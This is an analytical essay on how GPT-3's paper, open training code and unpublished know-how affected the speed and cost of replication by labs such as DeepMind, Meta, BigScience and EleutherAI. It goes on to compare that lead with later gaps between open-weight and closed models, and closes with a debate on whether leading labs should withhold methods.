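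His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He first asked when somebody would have used as much compute as GPT-3 did if earlier trends had continued. Two trends for language models reach that amount 9 and 17 months after May 2020, and three trends for AI models in general reach it after 22, 33 and 75 months. He combined these results with other methods and concluded that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months early. He then lowered the figure for the two labs, partly because Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising.

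If the speed-up was six months, DeepMind would have finished Gopher in June 2021 without it, instead of December 2020. Across the estimate's interval, that date ranges from January 2021 to June 2022. Cottier also cannot tell how much of the effect came from the paper, from inside information, or from the excitement that followed the API demonstrations.

### What experience was worth

Cottier estimates that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Four such people could replicate GPT-3 with about $10 million for compute, while only the top three to seven labs could do it with $2 million. His reasoning comes down to a formula:

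budget = base price × K × D / U

The base price is the cost of GPT-3's compute on rented A100s running at full speed, about $0.8 million at Google's 2022 rate of $2.93 an hour. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run, so failed trials raise it. D is the fraction of the rental price that the lab pays, and U is utilization.

| | K | D | U | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
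| Top lab with its own chips | 2 | 0.3 | 50% | $1.0 million |
| Small team renting chips | 5 | 0.63 | 30% | $8.6 million |

Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 2 in the difference between these budgets, and skill for a factor of about 4.

The teams that finished did better than he assumed newcomers would. Not counting repeated forward passes, their utilization ranged from 28% for EleutherAI's volunteers to 36% for BLOOM. K was about 1.5 for GPT-NeoX-20B and, estimated from emissions, about 2 for OPT-175B and 2.7 for BLOOM. Copied hyperparameters and Nvidia's code plausibly helped, because they spared these teams many trials and much tuning. But a team with a K of 10 would probably have run out of money and published nothing, so the teams that finished were probably more efficient than newcomers in general.

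### From $12 million to $1.7 million

Cottier estimates the compute cost of GPT-3's final run at $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) and that of OPT-175B at $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million), a sevenfold fall in under two years.

Much of it was hardware. An A100 has 2.5 times the peak speed of a V100, and in 2022 the two rented for similar prices. Cottier writes that the A100 can be up to six times as efficient, but he gets there by counting its larger memory as a further multiple, and memory does not speed up arithmetic by itself. He also puts GPT-3's utilization at 21%. OPT-175B reached about 35% without repeated forward passes, which is 1.7 times as much. Together these give

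2.5 × 1.7 ≈ 4.2,

and the remaining factor of 1.7 is well within the uncertainty about GPT-3's cost. Open code can claim credit only for part of the gain in utilization, because the A100's memory and faster links helped with that as well.

Cottier estimates that the whole projects, including tests and failures, cost $49 million and $6 million. He derived these figures largely by assuming that a project uses about three times the compute of its final run, so they are not independent evidence that the cost fell. He estimates that the core teams had 25 and 11 people, respectively.

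A published finding soon offered a further saving. In March 2022 DeepMind's researchers reported that labs had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. From their formula, Cottier calculates that a model with 15 billion parameters would match GPT-3's loss after 1.17 trillion tokens:

6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP,

or a third of GPT-3's compute. At 16 bytes per parameter, such a model needs 240 gigabytes in training, which fits on one server of eight A100s with some room for activations. A lab using this recipe would hardly need the pipeline code that Nvidia and Microsoft had worked so hard on. The finding came too late for most of the models in the table.

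### What the paper, the code and the know-how were each worth

The ranges below are rough judgements based on the cases. Only the first is Cottier's own.

| Material | Effect on a follower |
|---|---|
| The GPT-3 paper and its publicity, as evidence that scale pays | about 6 months saved (1 to 18) |
| The paper as a recipe | 2 to 4 weeks saved (0 to 3 months) |
| Open code, for DeepMind or Google | less than a month saved |
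| Open code, for a company with engineers and chips | 2 to 6 months saved |
| Open code, for a start-up or volunteers | at least 6 months saved, if they could have finished without it |
| Know-how that OpenAI could have published but did not | 2 weeks to 2 months lost |

If OpenAI had published nothing, a cautious company would have waited for somebody else to show that a model of this size was worth the money. Cottier estimates that this would have taken another six months, with the same wide interval. He made the estimate for DeepMind and Google, but it probably holds for other labs too.

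Cottier thinks knowing all of a model's hyperparameters saves 8% of the compute needed to replicate the model, with a range of 1% to 20%. In his detailed estimate, copying OpenAI's settings shortened EleutherAI's project by two weeks, though his summary gives one month. Meta's ten false starts, most with settings other than OpenAI's, suggest a similar saving. The saving is small because engineers would have found workable values anyway from earlier papers and a few trials.

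**The code.** Cottier finds it hard to quantify how much Megatron-LM helped. He instead estimates how much sooner labs would have finished if OpenAI had released its own training code as well. He guesses two months sooner for EleutherAI (one to six months) and two weeks sooner for Meta (one to six weeks), on top of any time Megatron-LM had already saved them.

The labs that wrote their own software give a better idea of how much work Megatron-LM replaced. DeepMind credited 23 people with Gopher's infrastructure and had a trained model within 14 months of starting to scale up. Huawei and its partners finished within 11 months of the GPT-3 paper, using a framework that Huawei already had. A company with a similar team might have needed three to nine months to write the equivalent of the 2021 code. Using the downloaded code also took time. The Tsinghua team spent much of February and March 2022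 dealing with bugs and slow training, so the net saving was perhaps two to six months. EleutherAI must have saved more, because its contributors were mostly part-time and, even with borrowed software, it took more than a year after starting its code repository in December 2020.

Labs typically lost one to four months to problems during training, and a logbook of OpenAI's know-how would have prevented only part of this. Meta lost a month to false starts and another 23 to 29 days during its final run. BigScience spent two months on a trial that failed, and the Tsinghua team spent four months on more than 30 failed trials. Meta could have learned about gradient clipping from such a logbook, and BigScience about starting values, but the logbook could not have helped Meta repair its rented servers or Tsinghua find the bug in its data loader.

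Adding up these figures would overstate the total time saved, because some of a project's tasks run at the same time. Suppose a lab's chips arrive in month 9, and open code lets it finish its software in month 3 instead of month 8. The training run starts in month 9 either way, so the code has saved work but no time. This is roughly what happened at Tsinghua, where the team would have had no cluster until late April even if it had solved the stability problems in February.

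### Faster labs and more labs

The formula for time saved doesn't apply to a lab that would never have finished without the published material. EleutherAI is probably such a case, and AI21 may be another, since a start-up with 60 employees could hardly have assigned 23 people to infrastructure.

The paper seems to have affected replication mainly in the first way, and the code in the second. Cottier thinks the openly published material related to GPT-3 had no significant effect on DeepMind and Google, apart from the insight that such models were so useful. For the smaller groups, the code removed an obstacle that money for chips alone would not have removed.

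The published material only slightly widened the range of groups that could replicate GPT-3. Cottier is 85% confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with over $10 million that works on machine learning, or from a partnership with one. No university or volunteer group built one alone. Free software reduced the number of specialists a lab had to employ, but the chips still cost a million dollars or more to use. BigScience and Tsinghua covered that cost with donated computing.

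### A check against later years

If published recipes were essential to fast followers, the followers should have fallen further behind once the leaders stopped publishing. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no information on how the company trained the model. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a survey of neural networks in astronomy, criticizes this omission in a footnote added after GPT-4 came out. Google and Anthropic have also published little about how they train their best models. In 2022, Cottier predicted with 70% confidence that the top three developers would become more closed.

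Open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, have not fallen far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis made some time after January 2025, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

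GPT-3's lead over downloadable models was much longer, at 23 months if OPT-175B counts as its equal and more if it does not. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. The gap between leading and downloadable models shrank from about two years to a few months while the leading developers were disclosing less.

It would be a mistake to conclude that recipes do not matter, because a great deal else changed.

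- Far more money and compute went into the followers' models.
- OpenAI had made a tenfold jump in size with GPT-3. Frontier models now come out often and in smaller steps, and a follower needs less time to match a smaller step.
- Other labs kept publishing. A team in 2026 can start from logs, code and recipes that did not exist in 2020, whatever OpenAI withholds.
- Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which passes on some of the benefit of a recipe without revealing it.
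- The leaders may have had better models in private, as Raschka points out.
- The choice of test matters a great deal. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. By SemiAnalysis's composite score, it was the first open model to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate the effects of compute and technique. It fits a regression to the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which would lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. It grew almost 5,000-fold between the best models of the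 first and last periods, while techniques shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

This supports the view that a shortage of chips held most followers back more than missing training recipes did. But a follower, unlike a leader, wants to match a score that somebody else has already reached, as cheaply as possible. Mertens and colleagues find that technique matters far more for that goal. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, and shared and proprietary techniques contributed about equally. The data are observational, and OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4.5, the top model in the last period, so that figure is an estimate.

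Later history therefore rules out only the strongest claim for published recipes, that followers cannot keep up unless the leader publishes. If OpenAI and Anthropic described their training in full, the gap between leaders and followers in 2026 might be two months, but these comparisons could not show that.

### Should labs withhold methods and tools?

Cottier thinks that leading developers should publish less. He wants advanced AI to arrive later and with fewer leading contenders, to allow more time to make it safe, and he thinks most published material works against this. He would guard algorithmic insights most closely, followed by training data, models, software tools and training code. He suggests private talks among the top labs about which insights to withhold, better information security, and an arrangement that lets outsiders train models on a dataset without receiving a copy. If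 respected researchers started such talks, he sees only a 20% chance that the labs would publish one fewer insight a year as important as DeepMind's finding on model size.

Cottier sees some evidence in GPT-3's case that withholding information slows replication. He estimates that OpenAI could have published the paper four months earlier. OpenAI also kept its training software private, so Nvidia had to spend time developing its own. Cottier adds that keeping the weights secret limited GPT-3's spread only because training was so expensive. As compute gets cheaper, limiting the spread of such models depends more on keeping methods secret.

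Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI published in reaction to this kind of secrecy. They all argued, Meta in the case of OPT-175B, that outsiders need direct access to large models to study their faults, and EleutherAI especially wanted safety researchers to have it. Meta still screened applicants for access to OPT-175B, and EleutherAI has said that it never had a policy of publishing all its work and weighs the benefits and harms each time.

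One of Cottier's own estimates supports the case for releasing code. He is 90% confident that training code released a year or more after a model speeds up the top developers by no more than a month, since they already have equivalent private code. So the code from EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience probably did little to speed up the leading developers. The two sides mainly disagree about the effect on everyone else. Cottier sees another lab able to train such a model as a potential contender and a source of risk, whereas BigScience set out to give universities and small companies that ability.

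Withholding details also has a downside that Cottier's estimates don't include. Wortsman and colleagues could use small models to study the instabilities of large ones because other teams had described what went wrong in their training runs. Without those descriptions, more labs would have repeated the same failures, and fewer people would understand them now.

How much a lab gains by keeping its methods secret depends on whether others discover them too. Megatron-LM made much of OpenAI's private software replaceable within a year. Some secrets seem to last longer, since Mertens and colleagues find that certain companies get many times more out of the same compute than small developers do. They find this mainly among smaller models, though, and at the frontier a lab's chips would do more to protect its lead than secrecy would.
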